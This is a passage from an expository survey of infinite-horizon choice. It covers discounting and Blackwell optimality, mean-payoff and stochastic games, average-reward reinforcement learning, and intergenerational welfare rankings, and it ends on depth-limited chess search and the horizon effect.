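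In their main result, Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite process has a threshold for γ above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal, and therefore has the best average. They give a formula for a safe γ that uses only the number of states and the sizes and denominators of the payoffs and probabilities. The formula is extremely conservative. For the eight-state process made up of P, Q and R, it gives 0.999…, with 116 nines, while the true threshold is 0.89. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so it would round the safe value to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that exact linear programming can still solve the problem in reasonable time in theory, and they list tighter bounds as future work.

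### Endless games against an opponent

The discussion so far has assumed a single chooser. In a *mean-payoff game*, two players move a token along arrows between places, and play never stops. Each arrow carries a payment from the second player to the first. The first player wants a high average payment, and the second wants a low one.

In a small example, two players move a token between places A and B. The first player moves when the token is at A, and the second when it is at B. Each move has a score, and the first player wants a high average score per move while the second wants a low one. At A, staying scores 1 and moving to B scores 0. At B, staying scores 3 and moving to A scores 4. If the first player always moves to B, the second does best by always moving back, because the round trip scores 4 over two moves, an average of 2, while staying at B averages 3. The first player prefers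 2 to the average of 1 from staying at A, so the game is worth 2.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1979 that minimax on a finite version of the game gives this value. The finite version ends as soon as the token returns to a place it has already visited, and its score is the average payment around that loop. Each player also has an optimal policy in the endless game that depends only on where the token is.

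When the players move at the same time, a policy that depends only on the current state may no longer be enough. In the *Big Match*, the second player secretly writes down 0 or 1 each day, and the first player earns one point for predicting it correctly. The game continues as long as the first player predicts 0. The first time he predicts 1, he gets a point that day and every day after if he was right, and nothing from then on if he was wrong.

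The second player can hold the average to 1/2 by tossing a coin. The first player can guarantee an average of almost 1/2, but not with a fixed rule. If he never predicts 1, the second player can write 1 every day, and the first player earns nothing. If he predicts 1 with some fixed probability each day, however small, the second player can write 0 every day. Sooner or later the first player will predict 1, be wrong, and earn nothing from then on. A fixed rule therefore guarantees him an average of only 0. With discounting, a fixed rule works. At γ = 0.99, predicting 1 with a probability of about 1 percent each day guarantees half of the greatest possible discounted total. As γ approaches 1, this probability shrinks to 0, and the rule approaches never predicting 1, which guarantees nothing.

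David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy that solves this problem in 1968. The first player keeps count of what his opponent has written and becomes more willing to predict 1 as the number of 1s grows. If the opponent mostly writes 0, the first player collects points by predicting 0 and has little reason to risk predicting 1.

In the Big Match, the first player needs the record of past play as well as a perfect evaluation function, whereas Shannon's perfect chess player needed only the function and a look one move ahead. The value of the Big Match is 1/2 on every day that the game is still open. A first player who compares only values will think that predicting 0 is always safe, since it leaves him in a position worth 1/2, and he may keep predicting 0 forever while his opponent writes 1.

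Mertens and Neyman (1981) proved in *Stochastic games* that every game between two players with opposed interests has a value if it has finitely many states and actions and both players can see the current state. Their short account, *Stochastic games have a value* (1982), states that for any small margin ε, the first player has a strategy that secures at least the value minus ε on average, both in the endless game and in every game longer than some number of stages N. The second player can likewise hold the first to at most the value plus ε. Neither needs to know how long the game will last. The value is the limit of the discounted values per period as γ approaches 1, so one number approximates the value for all sufficiently long horizons and all sufficiently patient players. Mertens and Neyman build the strategy by dividing the game into blocks. The player treats each block as a discounted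 game, with a discount factor that depends on the results so far.

The theorem covers games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. It doesn't carry over to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where traders can gain or lose together and a known last week can destroy cooperation in every earlier one. The finite number of states also matters. According to *Random Zero-Sum Dynamic Games on Infinite Directed Graphs*, there are few positive results on whether average values converge with infinitely many states, and there are known counterexamples.

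### The dispute over discounting in reinforcement learning

Most learning programs for continuing processes maximize a discounted total. Sometimes the discount factor γ reflects a real preference for early rewards, but Grand-Clément and Petrik note that elsewhere researchers introduce it only to make an algorithm converge or to steady its estimates. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that the practice is mistaken in principle.

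The objection starts from the standard definition of a best policy, which requires it to have the highest discounted value in every state. If the program can store a separate action for every state, such a policy exists. Large problems have too many states for that, so the program uses *function approximation*, in which a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, treats similar states similarly. That formula may be unable to represent the best policy. Suppose a cleaning robot can't tell the kitchen from the hall and has to turn the same way in both. Turning left is worth 10 from the kitchen and 0 from the hall, and turning right is worth the reverse. Neither policy is at least as good as the other in every state, so the definition doesn't pick one.

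Choosing between policies requires weighting the states. Naik and colleagues argue that weighting them by where the robot starts gives too much importance to the beginning of an endless life, since the robot may never see those states again. They think it makes more sense to weight each state by how often the robot visits it under the policy in question. With those weights, the expected reward at every step is the policy's average g, so the weighted discounted value is g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ). The policy with the highest average therefore ranks first at every γ. For example, at γ = 0.9 the machine that breaks down is worth about 54.1 when working and 33.7 when broken. Weighting these values by the share of time it spends in each state gives 0.8 × 54.1 + 0.2 × 33.7 ≈ 50, which is its average reward of 5 divided by 0.1.

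However, common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state rather than maximizing that weighted value, so γ does affect what they do. Naik and colleagues give the example of a choice between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. A program takes the 1 if γ is low and waits for the 2 if γ is high.

One defense of discounting is that γ only needs to be high enough. Blackwell's theorem supports this, and Grand-Clément and Petrik show how high is enough for any given finite process. Naik and colleagues accept that a critical γ exists, but they object that it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which isn't known in advance, and that learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik's threshold solves the first problem only in theory, for a process whose payoffs and probabilities are known, and it makes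 the second far worse because it is so close to 1. Their proof also covers only programs that can represent every policy.

The experiments support the worry about instability. Wan and colleagues trained four algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks, first with γ = 0.99 and then with 0.999, and measured the average reward. With the higher γ, it fell in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, though not all of the differences were statistically significant. When the task was to make a humanoid walk, with a restart after each fall, the advantage over random behaviour shrank by 42 to 75 percent. The main exception was Swimmer, where two of the algorithms increased their advantage about eightfold. This fits what Adamczyk and colleagues found about Swimmer's sensitivity to γ.

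The trouble follows from the formula g/(1 − γ) + h. At γ = 0.999 the machine is worth about 5,004 when working and 4,984 when broken. Only the difference of 20 helps in choosing actions, and a network whose estimates are off by 1 percent makes errors of 50. Subtracting the average reward from every payoff, called *reward centering*, removes most of the 5,000 and leaves values of about 4 and −16. Wan and colleagues found that reward centering improved or maintained performance in all the tasks they tried. A γ close to 1 still hurt performance on the larger tasks, though much less. A discounted algorithm with centered rewards mostly estimates the bias, which brings the discounted and average approaches closer together.

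Other researchers maximize the average directly. Adamczyk and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, the algorithm that struggled with Swimmer, to the average criterion. They report that their version outperformed three earlier average-reward algorithms on standard control tasks. They also observe that researchers usually judge programs trained on discounted reward by their total or average reward, so the discounted total is often a stand-in for what they want. That is a good reason to prefer the average when a process continues indefinitely and its early rewards are unimportant, but not when most of what matters comes early, as it would for someone who needs P's 10 to pay this month's rent.

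### Requirements on the whole endless run

Some goals are awkward to express as payoffs. A security robot may have to keep visiting both the front gate and the back gate forever. No finite record can show whether it has succeeded, because it could stop or resume its visits later. *Omega-regular* objectives are yes-or-no conditions of this kind on an entire endless run. An automaton with finitely many states reads the events one by one, and the run succeeds if marked steps of the automaton occur infinitely often.

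Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, translate a class of these conditions into average rewards, so that a policy with the highest average also has the highest probability of meeting the condition. The translation isn't trivial, because a robot that visited the gates on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would meet the condition yet average zero visits per day. In a finite process, however, a policy with limited memory can't keep lengthening the gaps like that, so visiting infinitely often means visiting with some positive frequency.

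The learner now has to keep track of the automaton as well as the robot, which creates another difficulty. Even if the robot can get from any place to any other, the automaton may enter a state that it can't leave, and then the guarantees for average-reward learning no longer apply. Kazemi and colleagues construct the automaton so that the combined process remains communicating. They report that their method learned optimal policies without restarts in tasks where earlier methods failed for this reason. The method can also handle two goals in order of priority, by maximizing an ordinary average payoff among the policies that meet the condition.

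The method covers only conditions that, once met, would still be met if any finite series of events were added at the start. Kazemi and colleagues call this property *absolute liveness*. "Never break a vase" lacks it, because one broken vase violates the condition permanently. A designer can weaken the condition to require only that, from some point on, the robot never breaks a vase. But a robot that breaks every vase in the building during its first week, and none afterwards, would meet that requirement.

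## Ranking endless futures without favouring earlier people

Discounting gives early outcomes the most weight and outcomes centuries away almost none, unlike a condition that ignores vases broken in the first week. A warehouse owner can justify discounting her income because both the earlier and the later money go to her. Over centuries, the benefits go to different people, so discounting gives earlier people's lives more weight than later people's.

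The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness" (quoted in Zame 2007, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*). Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less, and attributed the practice to weak imagination. He had sounded much less strict in an earlier after-dinner talk. According to the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the article concerned the rate for a whole society.

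### The Ramsey rule

Economists have two quite different reasons for giving later benefits less weight, and the *Ramsey rule* adds them together:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which a planner discounts extra consumption, meaning goods and services. The *rate of pure time preference*, δ, is the rate at which the planner discounts well-being itself just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra euro does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. An investment has to earn at least r to make up for both effects.

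The term ηg gives more weight to the consumption of poorer people. If people in 2130 are poorer than we are, g is negative and their consumption gets more weight than ours. Only δ favours earlier people whatever their circumstances. The table shows how much weight a unit of well-being keeps over time, including at years 41 and 900, the two dates that mattered for the waste containers.

| δ per year | after 41 years | after 100 years | after 900 years |
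|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% | 41% |
| 1% | 66% | 37% | 0.01% |
| 1.5% | 54% | 22% | 0.0001% |

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* lists δ = 0.1 percent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 percent for the British government's Stern Review of 2007, which give r = 1.4 percent. For the economist William Nordhaus's 2008 work, it lists δ = 1 percent, η = 2 and g = 2 percent, which give r = 5 percent. A benefit of 1,000 euros a century from now is worth about 247 euros today at Stern's rate and about 7 at Nordhaus's. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus argued that the review's call for immediate, sharp cuts in emissions depended decisively on its near-zero discount rate.

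However, δ accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between Stern and Nordhaus, so agreeing with Sidgwick settles only the smaller part of their disagreement. If Stern had used Nordhaus's δ and kept his own η and g, the 1,000 euros would still be worth about 100.

Nordhaus also attacked the low rate with an example, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*. In it, a "wrinkle" in the climate will cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, by the review's test, it would be worth giving up 15 percent of a year's world consumption today to remove it. With δ at 0.1 percent, the years after 2200 carry about 80 percent of the weight, so tiny annual losses add up to a large one. Nordhaus found this absurd. Someone who thinks that people in 2300 matter as much as we do might find it surprising but correct, at least if the forecast were certain.

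### Should δ be zero?

The main argument for setting δ to zero is impartiality. Curing a headache does the same good in 2130 as in 2030 if the patient and the circumstances are alike. Greaves also reports an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century, with a well-being of 50, or in the next, with 51, and the difference affects nobody else. Living later is better for her and worse for no one. But with δ at 1.5 percent, 51 units a century from now count as about 11, so a planner who discounts must rank her later life as the worse outcome.

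Discounting also raises a problem about the past. If the discount extends to past events, a death in 1900 was worse than the same death today. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret their choices. Greaves imagines Ben, who takes 60 percent off the value of a doughnut for each day he has to wait, but counts past doughnuts in full. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday, worth 0.4, over two on Wednesday, worth 0.32 together. By Wednesday neither option is in the future, so he values all the doughnuts equally and wishes he had chosen the two.

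Defenders of a positive δ, such as the economist Kenneth Arrow, answer that morality allows people to favour those close to them. But a parent who is allowed to save her own child first doesn't have to believe that other children's deaths are less bad. The permission limits what she is morally required to do, and it is odd to build it into a measure of how good outcomes are.

Arrow's stronger argument is that a zero δ would demand too much sacrifice. He calculated that, under assumptions that look plausible, the present generation would have to save more than two thirds of its income, largely for people who will be richer. A positive δ is one way to solve this problem, but a higher η also reduces the saving, because it gives less weight to the gains of the rich, and so does faster technical progress.

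Giving later years less weight because humanity may not survive to see them does not favour earlier people. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction produces the same weights as δ = 0.1 percent, just as the chance p that trading continues worked like a discount factor.

The remaining argument for discounting is technical, that endless totals need it to be finite. Greaves credits the economist Partha Dasgupta with the best practical reply, that any positive rate will do. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent a year would be enough, so the argument can't justify 1 percent.

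Ramsey avoided the infinite total without any δ. He assumed a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and minimized the total shortfall from it over all time. That total can be finite if a society reaches Bliss or approaches it fast enough. Under his rule for the best plan, the amount saved times the value of an extra pound of spending equals the present shortfall. In his example, Bliss is 8 units a year, and a family with £500 spends £200, which gives it 3 units. An extra pound of spending is worth about 1/60 of a unit, so the £300 saved times 1/60 equals the shortfall of 5, as the rule requires.

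John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey the intuition for the rule. Spending one more pound delays the whole approach to Bliss by 1/300 of a year. A year's delay loses 5 units of well-being, so spending the pound loses 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit, which is exactly what it gains. Ramsey admitted that his rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. The rule also works only if well-being has a ceiling that the better futures approach. If well-being keeps rising and falling forever, every future's total shortfall is infinite and the original problem returns.

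### Full impartiality contradicts itself

Suppose each generation's well-being is either 1 or 0. In a future called Odd, the odd-numbered generations get the 1s: (1, 0, 1, 0, …). In Even, the even-numbered generations do: (0, 1, 0, 1, …).

The *Pareto principle* requires that one future be ranked above another if at least one generation is better off in it and none is worse off. *Anonymity* requires that rearranging well-being levels among generations make no difference to the ranking. Both seem like minimal requirements for an impartial and benevolent planner, but they conflict if anonymity applies to every rearrangement of an endless sequence of generations.

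Raising the second generation in Odd from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which is better than Odd by the Pareto principle. But both futures have infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can pair the first 1 in one with the first 1 in the other, the second with the second, and so on, and do the same with the 0s. Each generation then has exactly one partner with the same well-being in the other future, so the improved future is a rearrangement of Odd. By anonymity, the two are equally good, which contradicts the Pareto ranking.

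Economists therefore usually settle for *finite anonymity*, which covers only rearrangements that move finitely many generations. Such a rearrangement can't make some generations better off and none worse off, because it leaves the total welfare of the generations it moves unchanged. Finite anonymity already rules out discounting, since swapping the welfare of generations 1 and 900 must not change how a future ranks.

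### A complete ranking that nobody can write down

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete and consistent ranking can satisfy finite anonymity, the Pareto principle and continuity. Continuity means that if a series of futures, all as good as X, gets ever closer to Y for all generations at once, then Y is also as good as X.

An example shows how treating generations impartially and requiring continuity can conflict with the Pareto principle. Generation 1 has a well-being of 1, and later generations come in blocks. Well-being rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps within each block, and there is a block for every whole number of steps. Suppose well-being is rearranged among generation 1 and the ten-step block so that generation 1 gets the block's 0, every generation in the block except the last moves up 0.1, and the last stays at 1. Only finitely many generations have moved, so an impartial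 ranking counts the result as equally good. No generation's well-being in this result differs by more than 0.1 from what it would be if generation 1 simply dropped to 0 and nobody gained. With the thousand-step block, the difference is at most 0.001. Longer blocks make it as small as we like, so continuity implies that generation 1's loss doesn't matter, which violates the Pareto principle.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking exists if we drop continuity. He began with a partial ranking in which X is better than Y if some finite rearrangement of X is a Pareto improvement on Y. He then used a general theorem that any such partial ranking can be extended consistently to all pairs.

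Even a complete ranking need not come with a score for each future. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function, continuous or not, can satisfy both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle. A short proof needs only futures in which each generation gets 0 or 1. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a list. For any real number s between 0 and 1, let F(s) be the future in which generation n gets 1 if the nth fraction is below s, and 0 otherwise. Raising one more generation from 0 to 1 must raise the score, which leaves a gap between the scores of F(s) and the improved future.

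Now take a larger number t. Infinitely many fractions lie between s and t, so F(t) has infinitely many more 1s than F(s). After at most one swap, F(t) is an improvement even on the improved version of F(s), so the gaps for different real numbers never overlap. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the scores can't exist.

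A designer who wants a numerical score can require less sensitivity to gains. If well-being has finitely many levels, the lowest level of any generation is a finitely anonymous score that rises whenever every generation gains. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) describes a stronger result by Petri, who found an explicit formula that also registers gains to a lasting positive share of generations. But no anonymous score can register every gain to infinitely many generations, because the generations that gain may become ever rarer. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) is part of the same search for the most sensitivity that a numerical score allows.

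Another drawback of Svensson's complete ranking is that the theorem he used relies on the *axiom of choice*, a set-theory assumption that lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proved that a complete ranking of this kind is necessarily non-constructive. His paper also describes a construction that shows where the picks are needed. If we add up well-being in Odd and Even generation by generation, Odd is ahead by 1 after every odd-numbered generation, and the two are level after every even-numbered one. Odd is therefore better if we treat the odd dates as decisive, and the futures tie if we treat the even dates as decisive. A complete ranking of this type requires a consistent set of choices about which of all the possible sets of dates are decisive. Such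 a set of choices exists if the axiom of choice is true, but nobody can specify it.

Zame had reached a similar conclusion in 2007 by a different route. He considers two futures drawn at random, with each generation's well-being chosen independently between 0 and 1. If a ranking is regular enough for probabilities to apply to it, the first future has a definite chance of beating the second. Rearranging finitely many generations doesn't change which future wins, and by a theorem of probability, any event unaffected by such rearrangements has a chance of either 0 or 1. Since the second future is equally likely to win, the chance must be 0, so almost all futures tie. But Zame shows how to take more than half of all futures and raise every generation in each of them slightly, so that the improved futures also make up more than half. The improved futures can't tie with the originals, so the two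 groups can't overlap, which is impossible when each contains more than half of all futures.

Therefore no such probability can exist, so the axioms used in almost all of economics, which include only a weak form of the axiom of choice, can't prove that the ranking exists. Even with the full axiom, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it has the required properties. Lauwers's theorem covers futures made up only of 0s and 1s, and it assumes only that the ranking is sensitive to gains by infinitely many generations.

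Zame also claimed, incorrectly, that every ranking with finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs without a strict order. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction to his paper, changed one step of Svensson's construction and obtained a complete ranking that puts almost every pair in strict order. Zame's other theorems survive, because they use the faulty step only where it is valid. A complete impartial ranking is still of no use for calculation, even if it puts almost every pair in strict order.

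### Comparing running totals

The rules that people can write down compare two futures, X and Y, directly. X's running lead is its total well-being so far minus Y's. Let L be the lowest level that this lead keeps returning to or settles at (its *limit inferior*). Under *overtaking*, X is better than Y if L is above zero. Under *catching-up*, X is at least as good as Y if L is zero or more. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced comparisons of this kind in 1965, and David Gale developed them in 1967.

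Odd's lead over Even is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, so L is 0. Even's lead over Odd is −1, 0, −1, 0, and so on, so L is −1. Overtaking does not rank the two, while catching-up ranks Odd first.

A third method, which Jonsson and Voorneveld studied in 2018, discounts the differences and then lets γ approach 1. For Odd against Even, the discounted difference is

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ),

which approaches ½. This is also the average of the running lead.

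| Rule | Odd against Even |
|---|---|
| Overtaking | no ranking |
| Catching-up | Odd is better |
| Limit of discounted differences | Odd is better, by ½ |
| Long-run average | equal |

Whether Odd should come first is less obvious than the table suggests. Swapping generations 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on for ever turns Odd into Even. Under finite anonymity, any finite number of these swaps makes no difference to the ranking, but the condition doesn't cover infinitely many at once. Lauwers discusses a stricter condition, *fixed-step anonymity*, under which rearranging generations within an endless series of equal-length blocks also makes no difference. It ranks Odd and Even equally and is consistent with the Pareto principle. Anyone who accepts it has to reject catching-up and the limit of discounted differences, because both rank Odd higher when its only advantage is that each good life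 comes one generation sooner.

These rules also leave some pairs of futures unranked. If X is (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and Y is (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), the lead alternates between 1 and −1, so catching-up can't rank them. For two futures drawn at random in Zame's way, the lead keeps changing sign, so there is almost never a ranking. Real options are seldom like that. If one policy gives each generation 0.6 on average and another gives 0.5, with independent ups and downs, the lead eventually grows without limit and all four rules agree.

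These comparisons also cannot be turned into ordinary scores. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no numerical function preserves the ranking given by von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion.

Another approach is to total the values using *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey the usual arithmetic. If ω is the infinite number of periods, then the earlier option Q, which gives 1 in every period, totals ω, and R, which gives nothing for five periods and 2 in every period after that, totals 2ω − 10. An extra 1,000 for Q gives ω + 1,000, so finite gains still count. The multiplier of ω is the long-run average, and the rest is the bias. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops this approach, which keeps the Pareto principle and finite anonymity but allows infinite rearrangements to change the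 value. Comparing Odd and Even still requires an arbitrary choice about whether ω is even, in which case they tie, or odd, in which case Odd leads by 1.

### When people come in no order

Running totals require counting people in some order, such as by generation, but people scattered through an infinite universe may have no natural order. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a rule for such cases in 1997. Under their rule, one world is better than another if it has a higher total for some finite group of people and its lead never falls below some fixed amount, however many more people we add to the group.

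Suppose Odd and Even contain the same people, who live one after another. Catching-up ranks Odd higher if we list people in order of birth, but Even higher if we list them as 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on. Vallentyne and Kagan's rule doesn't rank the two worlds, because we can always add enough people who do better in the other world. According to *Infinite utility* (2021), Bostrom doubted in 2011 that worlds like these can be ranked, and Amanda Askell argued that they are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If we instead count people at particular times, the order returns and one world again ranks strictly above the other.

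Askell's 2018 result explains why incomparability is hard to avoid. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) gives a proof that assumes a much weaker impartiality condition than full anonymity. This condition requires only that relabelling the people in the same way in both worlds doesn't change how the worlds compare.

In world 1, an infinite group of people, the Reds, all have good lives and nobody else does. In world 2, only the members of a separate infinite group, the Blues, have good lives. Pairing each Red with a Blue and exchanging their labels turns each world into the other. If a ranking that ignores labels put one world above the other, the exchange would reverse that order, so a complete ranking must rank them equal. World 3 is like world 1 except that one Red, Ann, has a bad life. There are still infinitely many other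 Reds to pair with the Blues, so world 3 is also equal to world 2. Worlds 1 and 3 must then be equal, although Ann is worse off in world 3 and nobody is better off.

Giving up completeness removes the contradiction, but it can leave far too many outcomes unranked. The Pareto principle alone satisfies Askell's conditions, yet it doesn't rank outcomes when some people gain and others lose. It doesn't even rank giving up one good life for a million others as an improvement.

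Other philosophers add up value over space and time instead of over people. Hayden Wilkinson defended a version of this in 2021, partly because counting by people leaves many realistic cases incomparable. His method compares totals over ever larger regions. A 1995 example by James Cain shows a possible drawback of this approach. Infinitely many immortal people fill space, and a sphere of misery grows outwards for ever. At every moment, only finitely many people are miserable and infinitely many are happy, so each moment looks good. But the sphere eventually reaches everybody, so each person is happy for a finite time and then miserable for ever. Adding up moments therefore gives the opposite answer to adding up lives. *Evaluating the Infinite* notes a further difficulty, that relativity complicates the structure any sum over infinite space would cover.

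### Choosing what to give up

A designer who wants a usable formula has to give up some desirable property, as existing rules do. A discounted total gives earlier generations more weight. The long-run average is unaffected by gains to finitely many generations, and overtaking and catching-up leave some pairs of futures unranked.

Giving up completeness also has a drawback. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues that two plausible principles together rule out many kinds of incomparable value. The first is that a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. The second, related to the Pareto principle, concerns what is good for each person. A designer who leaves some outcomes unranked may have to reject one of these principles when chance is involved.

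For many decisions, ranking futures without favouring earlier people causes little difficulty. Suppose the contamination from either waste container eventually decays, and after that the two futures are the same. The running lead then stops changing, and the better container is the one with the smaller total of costs and harm, whether the harm comes in year 41 or year 900. Overtaking, catching-up and the limit of discounted differences all give this ranking. The long-run average ranks the containers as equal, and a δ of 1.5 percent gives harm in year 900 almost no weight.

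The catching-up criterion may fail to rank two options when the choice between them has permanent effects and the lead in total value keeps switching from one to the other. The designer then needs a second rule for such pairs, such as the limit of discounted differences, or has to accept that the criterion gives no reason to choose one option over the other.

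## Stopping the search early and scoring the position reached

A criterion ranks whole futures, but an agent has to choose an action now and can't work out every future in full. The usual compromise is to work out the consequences for a limited number of steps, then use a score to account for everything that comes later. Chess programs do this because the end of the game is too far away to reach by searching. Chemical plant controllers also do it, since the process they control has no end. How well the method works depends on how accurate the score is and where the lookahead stops.

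### Minimax with a depth limit

Shannon adapted minimax to games that are too long to search completely. To choose a move for White, a program takes these steps:

1. It lists White's legal moves, Black's replies to each, and so on down to a fixed depth.
2. It gives every leaf a score, or the actual result if the game has ended there.
3. It works back towards the present, taking the lowest number where Black moves and the highest where White moves.
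4. It plays the first move of the best line, and searches afresh after Black's reply.

In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. Black chooses the reply with the lowest score, which is +1, −7 or −6 depending on White's move, so White chooses the move that leads to +1. The arithmetic is the same as in a search to the end of the game, but the nine scores are estimates.

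Shannon suggested a formula for them, which can be written compactly like this:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m + …

Each letter stands for White's number minus Black's: k, q, r, b, n and p for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, m for legal moves, and w for weak pawns. A pawn is weak if it is doubled, backward or isolated, which makes it hard to defend, and a pawn with two of these faults counts twice. The king's weight of 200 exceeds everything else combined, so losing the king outweighs any other gain.

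Suppose White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, White has five more legal moves, and everything else is equal. The score is 3 − 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, a lead of about a pawn and a half for White. Chess players already used the piece values as a rule of thumb, but Shannon called the 0.5 and 0.1 weights his own rough estimates.

Shannon deliberately left forks, discovered checks and other short-term tactics out of the formula, because a search finds them better than a formula can. He wanted the score to measure advantages that last longer than the lines the program calculates, such as a sound pawn formation or a rook on an open file.

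Even a shallow search is slow. In chess, three moves by each side lead to about a billion leaves, and at one microsecond per leaf a program would need more than 16 minutes for each move. Shannon contrasted this with an experiment in which Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud. One master considered only 44 positions before choosing, following some lines for one move and others for nine.

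### The horizon effect

White's score of 1.5 is misleading if Black can capture the extra knight on the next move. White would then be two pawns behind, and with the same lead in mobility the score would be −1.5. Shannon therefore wanted programs to apply the formula only to *quiescent* positions, in which no exchange of pieces is under way. He proposed a rough test that looks for checks and for pieces attacked by a less valuable piece or by more pieces than defend them. The program would search every line for at least two moves, then stop once the test found nothing or after about ten moves.

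A program that stops its search too soon can improve its score by pushing a loss one step past the end of the search, because whatever the score can't detect at the last step doesn't count. Hans Berliner named this problem the *horizon effect*, and his *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) traced it to an interaction between the score and the rule for ending the search.

Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives the classic example. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program searches three half-moves (White, Black, White) and then looks only for captures. If the bishop retreats first, a black pawn advances and attacks it, and the program finds that White will lose the bishop. But White can first push a pawn to attack a knight. Black captures the pawn, and the bishop retreats on the third half-move. Black then has no immediate capture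 that wins the bishop, so the program scores the bishop as safe and counts only the loss of a pawn.

One move later the threat is still there, and the program may trade a rook for a bishop to put it off again. By Shannon's weights, White has given up 1 + (5 − 3) = 3 points to postpone the loss of a bishop worth 3. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until a position in which they were well ahead became hopeless.

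Berliner also described the opposite mistake, in which a program takes a gain too early because it would otherwise fall outside the search. In one of his positions, White can advance a pawn at once and force Black to give up a knight for it. White comes out ahead, but then has to give checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. If White first made two quiet bishop moves, which Black couldn't prevent, White would be guaranteed a new queen. A search of three half-moves misses this because the queen appears after the search ends.

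Searching a little further only partly solves the problem. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program extended each new best line by two half-moves to see whether its advantage lasted. This exposes the pawn push in the bishop example but can miss a threat that takes two moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon doesn't remove the effect. He thought the postponed losses would disappear if programs selected moves by the same rules in the main search and in the search for a quiet position. He thought avoiding premature gains required chess knowledge, such as knowing that a pawn nobody can stop will still be there next move.

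Programs now routinely keep searching until the position is quiet, and many also look further after a check. The Chessprogramming wiki describes these extensions as ways to reduce horizon effects. It also quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992 called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

### When deeper search makes choices worse

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proves that, in an infinite class of games, searching deeper can make a program choose worse moves. These games have no draws, and every position offers the same number of moves. Wherever the choice matters, m of the moves are right and n are wrong, so a player who chooses at random is right with probability m/(m + n). For all but finitely many values of m and n and almost every pattern of scoring errors, a minimax player's chance of being right also approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper.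 At great depth, all the moves tend to receive the same backed-up score, so the program has to choose among them at random.

A calculation by Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, shows where the errors come from. Suppose it is your turn, you have two moves, and the score mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, with probability 0.1. Scoring your position directly is therefore wrong 10 percent of the time. Now look one move ahead and take the better of the two scores:

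| What your two moves really lead to | Chance that lookahead misjudges your position |
|---|---|
| two wins | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| one win, one loss | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| two losses | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |

Lookahead helps in the first two cases and hurts in the third, because one falsely good score is enough to make a lost position look won. This error becomes more likely as the number of moves grows. With 30 losing moves, the chance that at least one looks like a win is 1 − 0.9³⁰, about 96 percent. At the opponent's turn, taking the minimum favors falsely bad scores in the same way.

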